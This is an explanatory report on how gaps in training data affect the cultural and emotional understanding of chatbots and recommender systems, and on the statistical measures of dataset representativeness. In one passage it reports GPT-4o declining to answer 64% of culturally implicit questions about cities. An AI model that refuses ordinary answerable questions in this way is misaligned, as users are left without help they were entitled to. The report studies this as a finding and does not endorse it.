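# Cultural and Emotional Gaps in the Training Data of Chatbots and Recommender Systems

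## What is a coverage gap, and why does it matter?

A coverage gap is a group, place or kind of situation that is found among a system's users but is missing, underrepresented or mislabeled in its training data. Chatbots and recommender systems learn from records of what people have written, judged or chosen. A chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT learns from very large amounts of text, and then from ratings of its answers. A recommender system, the software that picks the next film on Netflix or the next video on YouTube, learns from what its users clicked, played and bought. Some people and situations appear often in these records, while others hardly appear at all.

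*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a street hung with white lanterns tends to evoke mourning in East Asian settings, where white lanterns are used at funerals, while people from elsewhere may find it tranquil or even festive. If someone in Taipei sends a photograph of the street to a chatbot that has learned only the festive reading and asks what to write to the family who live there, the chatbot will suggest congratulations. A chatbot that has learned only the mourning reading could suggest condolences for a couple who hung white paper lanterns at their wedding.

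One harm of coverage gaps is lost trust. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee et al., 2024) cites earlier studies in which culturally unaware chatbots alienated people of certain cultures, who eventually stopped using them. Gaps are more worrying when a system gives advice, because people act on it. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta et al., 2026) compares this to mental health care, where a lack of cultural competence has led to worse service for minority patients.

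### How a chatbot learns

Most companies disclose little about their training data. But the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, released a family of language models together with the data for every stage of training, so the order of training is easy to follow (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

The first stage is pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text, and the training procedure adjusts it after each error. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from crawled web pages, scientific PDFs and similar sources, then on another 100 billion that the team picked to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. The resulting model can continue a text but does not yet behave like a chatbot.

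Post-training teaches the model how to behave. The model first imitates example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. It then trains on preference data, which pairs a better and a worse answer to the same request, and learns to favour the better kind. Finally, it practises reasoning by attempting problems, and the training procedure rewards the attempts that pass a check. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

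Commercial models are trained in the same broad steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models as training data. Substantial post-training follows, and crowd workers help by selecting the answers they prefer. The card also states that "Output quality varies by language."

Different people contribute to each of these stages. The workers who compare answers are a separate and much smaller group than the people who write web pages. A few thousand judgements can therefore introduce a gap late in training, even when the pretraining text was broad.

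### How a recommender learns

A recommender's raw material is the interaction log, the record of clicks, plays, ratings or purchases. The classic way of using it is collaborative filtering, which recommends items because people with similar histories chose them. In its simplest form the system gives item *i* a score for user *u* by adding up over all other users *v*:

score(*u*, *i*) = Σ similarity(*u*, *v*) × choice(*v*, *i*)

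Here similarity measures how far two histories overlap, and choice is 1 if *v* picked the item and 0 otherwise. Conveniently, the formula needs no information about the music or film itself. A coverage gap would affect listeners whose taste few others in the log share. If thousands of others share the taste of a listener in Accra, their choices dominate the sum, but if only a dozen do, the sum consists mostly of weak matches with a very large number of strangers, who mainly have the hits in common.

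Large services have recently begun adapting language models to make recommendations. *PLUM* (Yi, Baugher and colleagues, 2025) describes a YouTube system, designed for billions of users, in which a language model is trained to generate the identifiers of videos a user might want. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix model trained on viewing logs turned into something like a conversation. One side gives the member's country, device, past viewing and a task, such as predicting the next title the member will play. The other side gives what the member did, such as playing a title, abandoning it or giving it a thumbs-up. Training then raises the scores of titles that led to long plays or strong explicit approval.

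Li and colleagues note that, before this training, off-the-shelf language models tend to over-recommend globally popular titles. A recommender of this type can thus have gaps from both the language model's training text and the service's log.

### Absent data, thin data and outsiders' labels

Sometimes the data is absent. A film added to a service this morning has no plays, so collaborative filtering gives it a score of zero for everyone. Engineers call this a cold start, and Li and colleagues reduce the problem by giving their model a fuller description of the film. The problem is harder for a whole community. If a service has never carried films in a language, it has no log of how speakers of that language choose among them, and fuller descriptions of individual films won't provide one.

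Thin data is more common in text. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, observe that a language model's training text is far more likely to mention Christmas than Diwali, and New York than Nairobi. Diwali does appear, probably in many documents, but the model has fewer examples to learn from about how the festival differs between regions and families, or what people say to each other on the day.

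Outsiders' labels are the hardest gap to spot, because the dataset can look complete. A collection could have thousands of photographs of East Asian streets in which annotators from another continent have mislabelled the white lanterns as "contentment", and counting photographs by country would not reveal the error. Anthropologists have long separated an outsider's account of what people do from one that includes those people's own explanations, and Adilazuarda and colleagues apply this distinction to language technology. Dai and colleagues avoided the problem by recruiting native speakers of each language, at least five for every scene. More data of the same sort would help with the first two gaps, but here it would only repeat the error more often.

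### What researchers mean by culture

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, examined 20 tests of language models and found that the tests treat culture in four ways. Some treat it as knowledge, such as foods and holidays. Others treat it as preference, meaning shared values and norms about what is acceptable, which researchers usually take from surveys. A third approach, which they call dynamics, looks at how people convey meaning in a particular conversation, given who is speaking, to whom and on what occasion. Tests for stereotypes treat culture as bias. Most of the prominent tests rely on knowledge and preference, so they leave out much of how culture shapes a conversation. A chatbot might state correctly that white lanterns appear at funerals and still reply cheerfully to a photograph of them.

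*Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (2022), an earlier framework, includes an easily forgotten element called "aboutness", meaning the subjects people care to talk about. (NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds language software.) A dataset could describe every culture accurately and still consist mainly of topics that matter to one of them.

Few researchers work from a definition of culture. Adilazuarda and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on culture in language models and found none that defined the word explicitly. The papers instead used a proxy, a countable stand-in for culture. Of these, 37 used region, 35 used language and 17 used both. In *CultureMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 375 papers and found that cultural datasets still rely more on coarse proxies than on established social science frameworks.

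Researchers use proxies for culture mostly for practical reasons. Software can detect a web page's language and a log can store a country code, but neither identifies a person's culture. Adilazuarda and colleagues consider the use of proxies sensible on the whole, but proxies are crude. Spanish, for example, is spoken in Madrid, Mexico City and Santiago, which differ culturally. One person also belongs to several cultures at once, through religion, class, profession and region, and different ones matter in different situations. The choice of proxies has a cultural slant too. Adilazuarda and colleagues argue that caste gets little attention because researchers' choices follow Western debates about diversity. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends treating proxies as partial views of culture, and warns that a supposedly cross-cultural test may cover only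 one slice of culture, such as trivia. Similarly, counting English pages doesn't show how much of their content is British, Nigerian or Singaporean.

Another recurring label in this literature is WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), which describes the populations that psychologists have studied most. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, summarising earlier work on emotion, report that language models' answers are consistently closest to WEIRD interpretations.

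### How emotion varies between cultures

Psychologists often place emotions on two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from calm to excited. Fear is unpleasant and high in arousal, while sadness is unpleasant and low in arousal. Amusement and contentment are both pleasant, but amusement is higher in arousal.

Cultures differ in which feelings people value. Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007) distinguish the feelings people have from those they would like to have, which they call "ideal affect". In their earlier research, European American adults valued excitement and enthusiasm more than Hong Kong Chinese adults did, and calm and peacefulness less. They then used one survey and three experiments to trace such differences to people's goals in dealing with others. According to *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?*, a study of Japan and Brazil, Latin American settings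 favour excitement over calm because lively positive expression helps relationships there, while excitement can harm relationships in East Asian settings, so the differences are not simply between the West and the rest of the world.

People also follow different rules about when to show a feeling, which psychologists call display rules. *Tears of Joy as an Emotional Expression of the Meaning of Life* recounts the classic experiment, in which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen showed a film to Japanese and American participants. With a stranger in the room, the Japanese viewers tended to cover negative feelings with smiles and the Americans did not. *Mapping expressive differences around the world* surveyed more than 5,000 people in 32 countries about display rules. Some patterns held everywhere, including more expression towards one's own group than towards outsiders, but individualist and collectivist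 cultures differed in how much expression they endorsed overall and in their norms for particular emotions. According to research reviewed in *Emotion displays in media*, Indian, Korean and Iranian children hide anger more from their parents than from their peers, while American and Dutch children do the reverse. A chatbot that sees only a polite message has little basis for telling whether the writer is content or hiding anger.

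Cultures also differ in which emotions a given event evokes. *Emotions in “the world”* (Boiger, De Deyne and Mesquita, 2013) compared the United States with Dutch-speaking Belgium, two rich, individualist Western societies, and found that everyday practices promote anger in the United States and shame in Belgium. So a dataset could cover "the West" thoroughly and still misrepresent Belgians if most of it were American.

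Coverage gaps are easy to overstate. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) showed the same 2,185 short videos to English-language and Japanese participants. Reports of specific feelings matched closely across the two groups, though ratings of valence and arousal matched less well than many of the specific feelings. Many facial movements accompanied similar experiences in both groups but differed in intensity. The Japanese sample had only 61 people, and the researchers told everyone to use their faces expressively, which is an odd way to study display rules. The weaker match on valence and arousal may also partly reflect how people understood the questions in each language. Still, the study is decent evidence that people in different cultures share much of their emotional repertoire, and that a system trained on one group's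 feelings should get a fair amount right about another's.

### The causal claim and its rivals

The usual explanation for culturally inappropriate responses is gaps in the training data. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) hypothesise in *The Culture Funnel* that a model has few opportunities to learn culturally appropriate behaviour where cultural information is sparse or too concentrated. Plum and colleagues call skewed training data a major reason for models' narrow viewpoint, though they doubt that broader data alone would fix it. The usual explanation is plausible, and if it is correct, adding the missing data should improve the responses. There are at least three competing explanations.

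Another possible explanation is post-training, which Sahu and colleagues themselves write often pushes behaviour towards dominant norms even when the pretraining text was diverse. The model would then have learned the funeral meaning of white lanterns but rarely include it in its answers. This explanation overlaps with the coverage-gap explanation because post-training data can have gaps too. The two differ when the cause is a decision, such as rewarding one cheerful style for all users.

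Another is the objective, the quantity that training maximises. GenRec's objective is long-term value to the member, which Li and colleagues use as a stand-in for satisfaction and retention. A cruder system that maximised the chance of a play might favour global hits even with a perfect log of local music, since a hit is the safest guess when the system has little data about a person.

The third is missing context about the user. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compared English questions that named a culture with questions in the local language that left the culture implicit, and found that models did better when the question named the culture. Without that cue, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities. Naming a country adds nothing to the training data, so if it fixes an answer, the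 model already had the knowledge. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which covered roughly 80 models and 13 locales, also found that poor answers in a local language often come from weak command of the language rather than missing cultural knowledge. That is arguably still a data problem, but the remedy would be more text in the language, on any subject.

The result that is hardest to explain by missing data alone concerns European Americans, a group with plenty of data. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used a study of 598 people in which Latin Americans more strongly expressed emotions that bind people together, such as friendliness and guilt, and European Americans more strongly expressed emotions that assert the self, such as pride and anger. The researchers gave the same questions to six language models, asking them to answer as a member of each group. All six rated the binding emotions higher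 for both groups, which reversed the human result for European Americans. A post-training process that rewards warmth could produce this pattern. The researchers varied the sampling temperature (how random the output is), the prompt language and the answer format, but these tests don't show whether post-training was the cause.

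## How is the representativeness of a dataset measured?

Representativeness is how closely a dataset matches a target population, meaning the people or situations it should stand for. Measuring it therefore starts with choosing a target, and a dataset that matches one target may match another poorly.

Suppose half the speakers of a language live in country A, 30% in country B and 20% in country C. A team collects web pages in that language, and 80% of the pages come from A, 15% from B and 5% from C. This dataset matches the speakers poorly. But if A is richer and better connected, the language's internet users could well be split 80/15/5 too, and the dataset would then match them exactly.

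### Choosing a target

Datasets are commonly compared with the population of speakers or internet users, but a company can also compare them with the people who already use its product. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes how Pinterest checks an evaluation dataset by sorting its items into clusters of similar content and comparing the mix with a large sample of live traffic. Live traffic is convenient because the company already has it, but it leaves out people who tried the product and stopped using it. If a chatbot handles life in country C badly, people in C will use it less, and a dataset with little from C will then look representative.

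Sometimes the target is a list of situations the dataset should cover. Very few messages to a chatbot come from someone who has just lost a parent, but a bad reply to that person does unusual harm, so a developer may want plenty of such examples from every culture, however rare they are in real traffic.

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Should Be Generated?* that the measured mismatch depends on the target used for comparison. They asked six language models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, so the mismatch is larger when the target is the workforce. Across 12 places and six roles, replacing a target based on each place's population with equal shares changed the measured mismatch by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to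 1. Zheng and colleagues argue that accurate statistics can't settle which target is right. Choosing today's workforce as the target assumes that models should reproduce it, including the effects of past discrimination.

Global targets need the same kind of argument. In *The Global Representativeness Index*, Hadfield and Konya (2026) count every person in the world equally by default, but accept that a climate survey might give more weight to vulnerable countries. They also offer a target based on the square root of each group's share, which gives small groups more weight. With this target, the 50/30/20 split would become roughly 42/32/26.

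Targets also go out of date. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) describes how American life insurers in the 1880s charged Black customers the standard rate for two-thirds of the standard benefit. The insurers justified this with mortality figures from the years after slavery, and campaigners replied that those figures could not represent the future. Training text also records the past, so it may match how people mourned or married a generation ago better than how they do now.

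### What "representative" can mean

People who agree on a target can still disagree about what it means to represent it. According to Chasalow and Levy, the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær, who proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, wanted an "approximate miniature" of the population. In a miniature, each group has the same share of the dataset as of the population. Other researchers want coverage, which only requires every group to appear. Still others want enough cases of each group for a system to learn from, which usually means giving small groups more than their share.

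Matching a population's proportions can conflict with including enough examples of small groups. A group that makes up 0.1% of users gets ten examples in a proportional sample of 10,000, which is probably too few. Chasalow and Levy note that researchers use "representation bias" both for samples with the wrong proportions and for small groups that get worse results from a sample with the right ones. Adding examples from a small group can improve its results but distort the proportions, and restoring the proportions can undo the improvement.

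No dataset can be a complete miniature of a population, because it would have to match the population on every characteristic and every combination of characteristics. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (2026) examines Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a dataset of a million artificial profiles of Korean people. Its mix of provinces, sexes and ages was close to official statistics, but its share of unmarried people was 9.3 percentage points too low.

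Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, compared miniatures with coverage using US census records. They trained simple models to predict income in California from samples of about 31,000 people. One sample was a miniature by age, sex and race, and another, chosen for coverage, favoured people who had few others like them in the data. The miniature gave better predictions for Californians overall, with a mean squared error of 0.79 against 0.83. The coverage sample gave smaller disparities between White and Native American residents, and its model outperformed the miniature's in 41 of the 50 other places tested (the remaining states and Puerto Rico). That favours coverage for a product that will spread to new countries, although predicting income is a very different task from holding a conversation.

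Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 108 dataset papers from a 2021 machine learning conference and found that 61% appealed to coverage and 14% to a miniature of the population. In *Position*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets presented as diverse and found that only 53% explicitly justified the need for diverse data.

### The measures and what they miss

In the formulas below, *pᵢ* is group *i*'s share of the dataset, *qᵢ* is its share of the target population and *k* is the number of groups. Dataset 2 has the shares of Dataset 1 in reverse order, with 5% of its pages from A, 15% from B and 80% from C.

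| | Split (A/B/C) | Representation ratios | Normalised entropy | Gini coefficient | Jensen–Shannon divergence from speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 50/30/20 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Dataset 1 | 80/15/5 | 1.6, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.078 bits |
| Dataset 2 | 5/15/80 | 0.1, 0.5, 4 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.312 bits |

The **representation ratio** compares a group's share of the dataset with its share of the population:

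ratio = *pᵢ* / *qᵢ*

A ratio of 1 is an exact match. C's ratio in Dataset 1 is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, so C has a quarter of the pages it would have if pages matched its share of speakers. The ratio identifies which group is underrepresented but not how much data that group has, since 0.25 could mean five pages or five million. Some papers use the similar name "representation rate" for a different quantity. In *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025), it is a group's size divided by the size of the largest group, so even a dataset that matched the speakers' shares exactly would score only 0.4 for C.

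The **number of groups covered** is a count of the groups that have at least some minimum number of items, *τ*:

covered = number of groups with at least *τ* items

*Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets* (2023) gives 50 as an example of the minimum count *τ*. If Dataset 1 has 1,000 pages, exactly 50 come from C, and all three countries pass. If it has 100 pages, only A passes. This measure suits situations that a system must handle however rare they are, because it needs no population figures. But it ignores proportions, so C would also pass in a billion-page dataset with only 50 pages from it.

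**Normalised entropy** measures how evenly the data is spread:

entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* / log *k*

The score is 0 when one group has all the data and 1 when all groups have equal shares. Datasets 1 and 2 both score 0.56 because the formula uses only the sizes of the shares, not which country has each one. The speakers themselves score 0.94, so a dataset that scored 1 would not match them. The score also depends on which groups the analyst lists. Adding seven countries with no pages to the list would lower Dataset 1's score from 0.56 to 0.27.

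The **Gini coefficient**, which economists use for income inequality, measures concentration. For shares that add up to 1, it is

Gini = Σ |*pᵢ* − *pⱼ*| / *k*, counting each pair of groups once

For Dataset 1 this is (0.65 + 0.75 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.5. Equal shares give 0, and the coefficient approaches 1 when one of many groups has nearly everything. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) reports a coefficient of 0.92 for the countries where creators of text datasets are based. That is very concentrated, but the coefficient has the same weakness as entropy: it would be just as high if the creators were equally concentrated in different countries.

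**Jensen–Shannon divergence** brings in the target:

JSD = ½ Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ* / *mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ* / *mᵢ*), where *mᵢ* = (*pᵢ* + *qᵢ*) / 2

One half of the formula measures how far the dataset is from the average of the two distributions, and the other half measures how far the population is from that average. The result is 0 bits if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no group in common. Dataset 1 is 0.078 bits from the speakers, and Dataset 2 is four times as far, at 0.312 bits. The two datasets are equally even, so evenness doesn't show how well a dataset represents the speakers.

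A dataset can leave out a small group entirely and still have a low divergence. If the group makes up 1% of the population and the dataset is otherwise perfect, the divergence is only about 0.005 bits. There is also no fixed threshold for a large divergence. *GEMCo* (2026), which compares a releasable set of counselling conversations with confidential ones, therefore splits the confidential data in half and measures the divergence between the halves to show how much to expect by chance. Readers comparing papers also need to check whether each one reports the divergence or its square root, which behaves more like an ordinary distance and would be 0.28 for Dataset 1.

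Hadfield and Konya prefer a simpler measure, total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|. It is the fraction of the data that would have to move to another group to match the target, which is 30% for Dataset 1 and 60% for Dataset 2. Their index is 1 minus this distance. They applied it to seven rounds of Global Dialogues, an international survey about AI with roughly 1,000 people per round. The survey averaged 0.99 on gender, 0.60 on country and 0.34 on country, gender and age combined, so how representative it looks depends heavily on how finely one divides the population. Some of the drop is unavoidable because 1,000 people can't fill all 2,699 combinations, and even an ideal sample of that size would score about 0.79.

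**Wasserstein distance** is for groups that have an order, such as answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". With equal steps between answers, and scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

distance = Σ |*Pᵢ* − *Qᵢ*| / (*k* − 1)

where *Pᵢ* and *Qᵢ* are running totals of the shares up to answer *i*. Suppose that 50% of local people find a street scene unpleasant, 30% neutral and 20% pleasant. If a dataset's labels shift 20 percentage points from unpleasant to neutral, the distance is 0.1. If the same 20 points go to pleasant, it is 0.2. Total variation distance would be 0.2 in both cases. Wasserstein distance makes little sense for countries unless the analyst can say how far apart they are. Listing the countries as A, B, C puts Dataset 1 at 0.225 from the speakers, and listing them as B, A, C puts it at 0.15.

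A survey researcher with Dataset 1 might count each answer from C four times. Hadfield and Konya use the design effect, Σ *qᵢ*² / *pᵢ*, to measure how much precision is lost through such reweighting. It is 1.7 for Dataset 1 and 5.7 for Dataset 2, so 1,000 reweighted answers would be about as precise as 584 and 177 properly sampled ones. Reweighting can't help a group with no answers. The loss is harder to calculate for chatbot training, but repeating the same few pages from C adds no new information about C.

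Measures without a target remain popular because they are easy to compute. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) trained models on five different selections of chest X-rays to detect collapsed lungs. Image and patient-record diversity scores that used no reference dataset had correlations of at most 0.4 with the models' accuracy, while a score that compared the images with a reference set correlated more strongly. Five selections of X-rays are very weak evidence about culture, but the result is consistent with the three-country example.

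### What language and country labels miss

All these formulas require someone to sort the data into groups first, usually by language or country, so they miss any differences the labels don't capture. Country labels, for example, don't capture variation within a country. If every Indian page in a dataset came from English-speaking professionals in Mumbai, India's ratio could still be exactly 1. Language labels have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues describe a collection of English tweets from six countries, including the United States and Ireland, that left out English-speaking countries such as Botswana and Singapore.

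Migration also makes it hard to label data by culture. A language detector would label a Turkish family's messages from Berlin as Turkish, and sorting by country code would place them under Germany. Neither label identifies the family as Turkish Berliners, whose habits may differ from those of both people in Ankara and their German neighbours. Music services have the same problem with musicians who move abroad.

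Labels can also reflect what a text is about rather than who wrote it. *Dataset Geography* (2021) finds the places that a dataset mentions and compares them with where the language's speakers live. This works well for spotting neglected places, but it counts a Canadian's travel blog about Nairobi towards Kenya. The location tags that Sahu and colleagues use also record a text's subject, not its origin. The difference matters because datasets in languages of the Global South almost always draw on North American or European creators and websites, according to *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), though it adds that this is hard to measure precisely. Ideally, a dataset should have separate labels for the place a text describes and the place its author comes from.

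### How uncertain are the labels?

Even a sensible label can be applied wrongly, and small error rates matter most for small groups. Suppose half the pages in a collection are English and 0.1% are Swahili. If a language detector mislabels 1% of the English pages as Swahili, those errors make up 0.5% of the collection, and about five in six pages labeled Swahili are really English.

Cultural labels are harder still, because people disagree about them. Researchers estimate how much by giving the same items to several annotators and calculating inter-annotator agreement. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

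α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means the annotators agree no more often than they would by chance. The correction for chance matters when one label is very common. If two annotators each mark 5% of texts as cultural and disagree on 5% of all texts, they agree on 95%. But random marking at those rates would produce disagreement on only 9.5% of texts, so alpha is about 0.47. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended relying on labels with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between about 0.67 and 0.8.

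Sahu and colleagues asked three annotators per language to check labels in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean and two written forms of Chinese. Agreement on the location of a text ranged from 0.47 to 0.94. Agreement on what kind of cultural content it had, if any, ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, below Krippendorff's minimum in every case. Labels this noisy can probably support a claim that one dataset has several times as much cultural content as another, but can't support one about a difference of a few percentage points.

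Annotators can agree on a wrong label. For example, outsiders who all read white lanterns as festive could reach an alpha of 1. Low agreement may reflect a real difference between cultures rather than a fault. Zhao and colleagues warn that majority voting can systematically erase some groups' views, and that agreement scores may be unsuitable for a dataset meant to include a range of perspectives. It is better to calculate agreement within each cultural group and then between groups. If people in Taipei agree with each other, and people in Toronto agree with each other but not with those in Taipei, the dataset needs both labels.

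### Measuring the data and measuring the answers

Researchers apply the same formulas to a model's answers, which makes it easy to confuse a skewed dataset with a skewed model. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) reports an average Gini coefficient of 0.77 for Indian languages, but this measures how unevenly language software performs across them, not how unequal their data is.

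To measure how representative a model's answers are, researchers usually compare them with a population survey. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from Pew Research Center surveys of 12 Asian countries and territories. For several language models, it compares the probability the model gave to each answer option with the share of people who chose that option. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) makes a similar comparison with the World Values Survey, using Wasserstein distance because the answers have an order.

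A poor match with a survey doesn't prove that the training data lacked the people surveyed. In Czolgowski and Iyasele's comparison of three models and three countries, the worst match was between Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model, and Chinese respondents. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked models questions such as what values shape family life, and let them choose which place to describe. They found the first clear signs of a regional preference after supervised fine-tuning, so an audit of the pretraining text alone could have missed the cause.

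A representative dataset does not guarantee representative answers. If 60% of the people in a dataset prefer tea and 40% prefer coffee, a model that always gives the most likely answer will recommend tea every time. Comparing a model's answers with survey results is also a narrow test, because a model could match a country's opinions on religion exactly and still write a terrible condolence message to someone who lives there.

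### Could the same measures work for emotion?

The formulas would also work for emotion. Jensen–Shannon divergence could compare the mix of grief, pride and anger in a dataset with the mix in people's lives, and Wasserstein distance suits ratings of valence and arousal because those scales have an order. But a target distribution for emotion is hard to find. The United Nations publishes how many people live in each country by age and sex, but no census counts how many people are hiding their anger from a parent. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which concerns software that needs safety approval, points out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown.

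To build a target, a developer would need at least a list of emotional situations that makes sense in every relevant culture and an estimate of how often each one arises. The list is hard to write because embarrassing one's in-laws may deserve its own entry in one country and seem trivial in another. The developer would also have to decide whether to count all the situations people live through or only those they bring to a chatbot. Each example would then need a label from the person who had the feeling, or at least from someone of the same culture.

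The closest substitutes are records from particular settings. *GEMCo* compares the emotions of clients in its releasable conversations with those in real counselling data, but the real data represent only people who go to counselling. A chatbot company could use its own conversations in the same way, but these would leave out people who gave up on the chatbot.

A developer can run some checks without knowing how common a situation is. For a single scene, such as the street with white lanterns, the developer can use local people's ratings as the target and measure how far the dataset's labels are from them with Wasserstein distance. The developer can also set a minimum count, such as 50 condolence messages in each language, written by people who grew up speaking it.

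## Whose culture is in the text that chatbots learn from?

A non-profit called Common Crawl copies billions of web pages and shares them for free, and much of the text that chatbots learn from comes from these copies. Developers filter the pages and add other sources such as books and code. Audits of public datasets have found far more English than the number of English speakers would suggest, most of it with American spelling. They have also found much less explicitly cultural material in post-training data than in web text, although this second finding is less certain than it appears.

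### Languages on the web

*Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work* (San Martín, 2025) reports that English made up 42.08% of one of Common Crawl's late-2025 releases, followed by Russian at 6.48%. These figures are shares of pages, classified by the main language a program detects in each, so a long essay counts the same as a one-line notice. English has a slightly larger share of whole websites, at 49.5% in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*.

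Whether English's 42% share is too large depends on what the dataset should represent. Skrenta (2026) wrote in *Q2 2026 Update* that Common Crawl's dataset should be "representative of the open web", and by that standard English may even be slightly underrepresented. Relative to the world's population, however, English is heavily overrepresented. Roughly 1.5 billion people speak it, a little under a fifth of humanity, which gives a representation ratio of about 2.3. If only native speakers are counted, the ratio is about 9.

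Some languages with tens of millions of speakers have almost no text in the data. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report on a 2026 release, puts Gujarati at 0.0127% of pages. Gujarati has about 65 million native speakers, or 0.8% of the world's population, so the ratio of its share of pages to its share of speakers is about 0.016. Amharic, with about 35 million speakers, has 0.0046% of pages and a ratio of about 0.011. The 1.7 billion in the report's title is a rough guess, because the software traced speaker numbers for only seven of the 122 languages it lists. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* describes the same pattern for languages of low- and middle-income countries, including some with hundreds of millions of speakers.

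These ratios understate the speakers' presence, since many Gujaratis also write online in English or Hindi. Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have no ratio, because Common Crawl's language detector recognises only 160. Common Crawl has asked speakers of other languages to suggest pages, and Vaughan (2025) reports that 67 people had contributed more than 4,700 web addresses. A crawler can follow links from each address to many more pages, but the effort is still small for an archive of Common Crawl's size.

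Developers don't have to copy the web's mix of languages, and some have used a larger share of English. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, cite training data that was about 93% English for GPT-3 (2020) and 90% for Llama 2 (2023). Both models are long out of date, and a current model's mix could be quite different.

### Where the pages come from

Finding out which country a page comes from is much harder. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large public collections built from Common Crawl. They used only web addresses, which sometimes contain a clue such as ".br" for Brazil. This gave a region for just 25.6% of the documents, so the origin of most of the text remains unknown. Even the labels they were most confident in matched the region declared on the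 page only 41% of the time, and the location of the server 22% of the time.

San Martín cites an older estimate that computers in the United States hosted 51.3% of C4, a cleaned copy of part of Common Crawl, with India next at 3.4%. But American companies host websites for customers worldwide, so this is weak evidence about who wrote the text.

Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British spellings and words and counted them in six pretraining datasets. The American share of spellings ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of books. For vocabulary, the American share ranged from 61% to 75%. In 21 post-training datasets, 76% of the spellings and words counted were American.

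If the target is native English speakers, 76% is only modestly above the American share, since about two-thirds of them live in the United States. The surplus is much larger if the target also includes the many people in India and Nigeria whose schools teach British conventions. The count is somewhat noisy because "-ize" endings are acceptable in British English and plenty of people outside the United States prefer American spelling. It is still a decent measure of which standard appears most often in a model's training data, though it is a poor measure of whose lives the text describes.

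### What the filters remove

Raw web pages contain a lot of spam and repetition, so developers discard most of them. Early filters used lists of banned words. The makers of the C4 dataset removed every page that contained a word on their list, and researchers found in 2021 that this affected some communities more than others.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Data Caricatures* for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It has its own grammar, in which "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. Their counts imply that the blocklist removed about 8% of all documents in C4 but 37% of those a classifier had identified as African American Language.

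But the classifier was unreliable. Native speakers found features of the language in 45% of the documents it classified with the least confidence, but in only 23% of those it classified with the most. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. So the language is even rarer than the counts suggest, and part of the 37% may be pages about rap.

The text that remained often represented the language poorly. The annotators thought 51% of the texts with features of the language were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-generated, and others came from companies imitating the style on social media. About 12% of the documents the classifier picked out of C4 overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. A model trained on this data could learn that Black Americans talk like song lyrics and advertisements.

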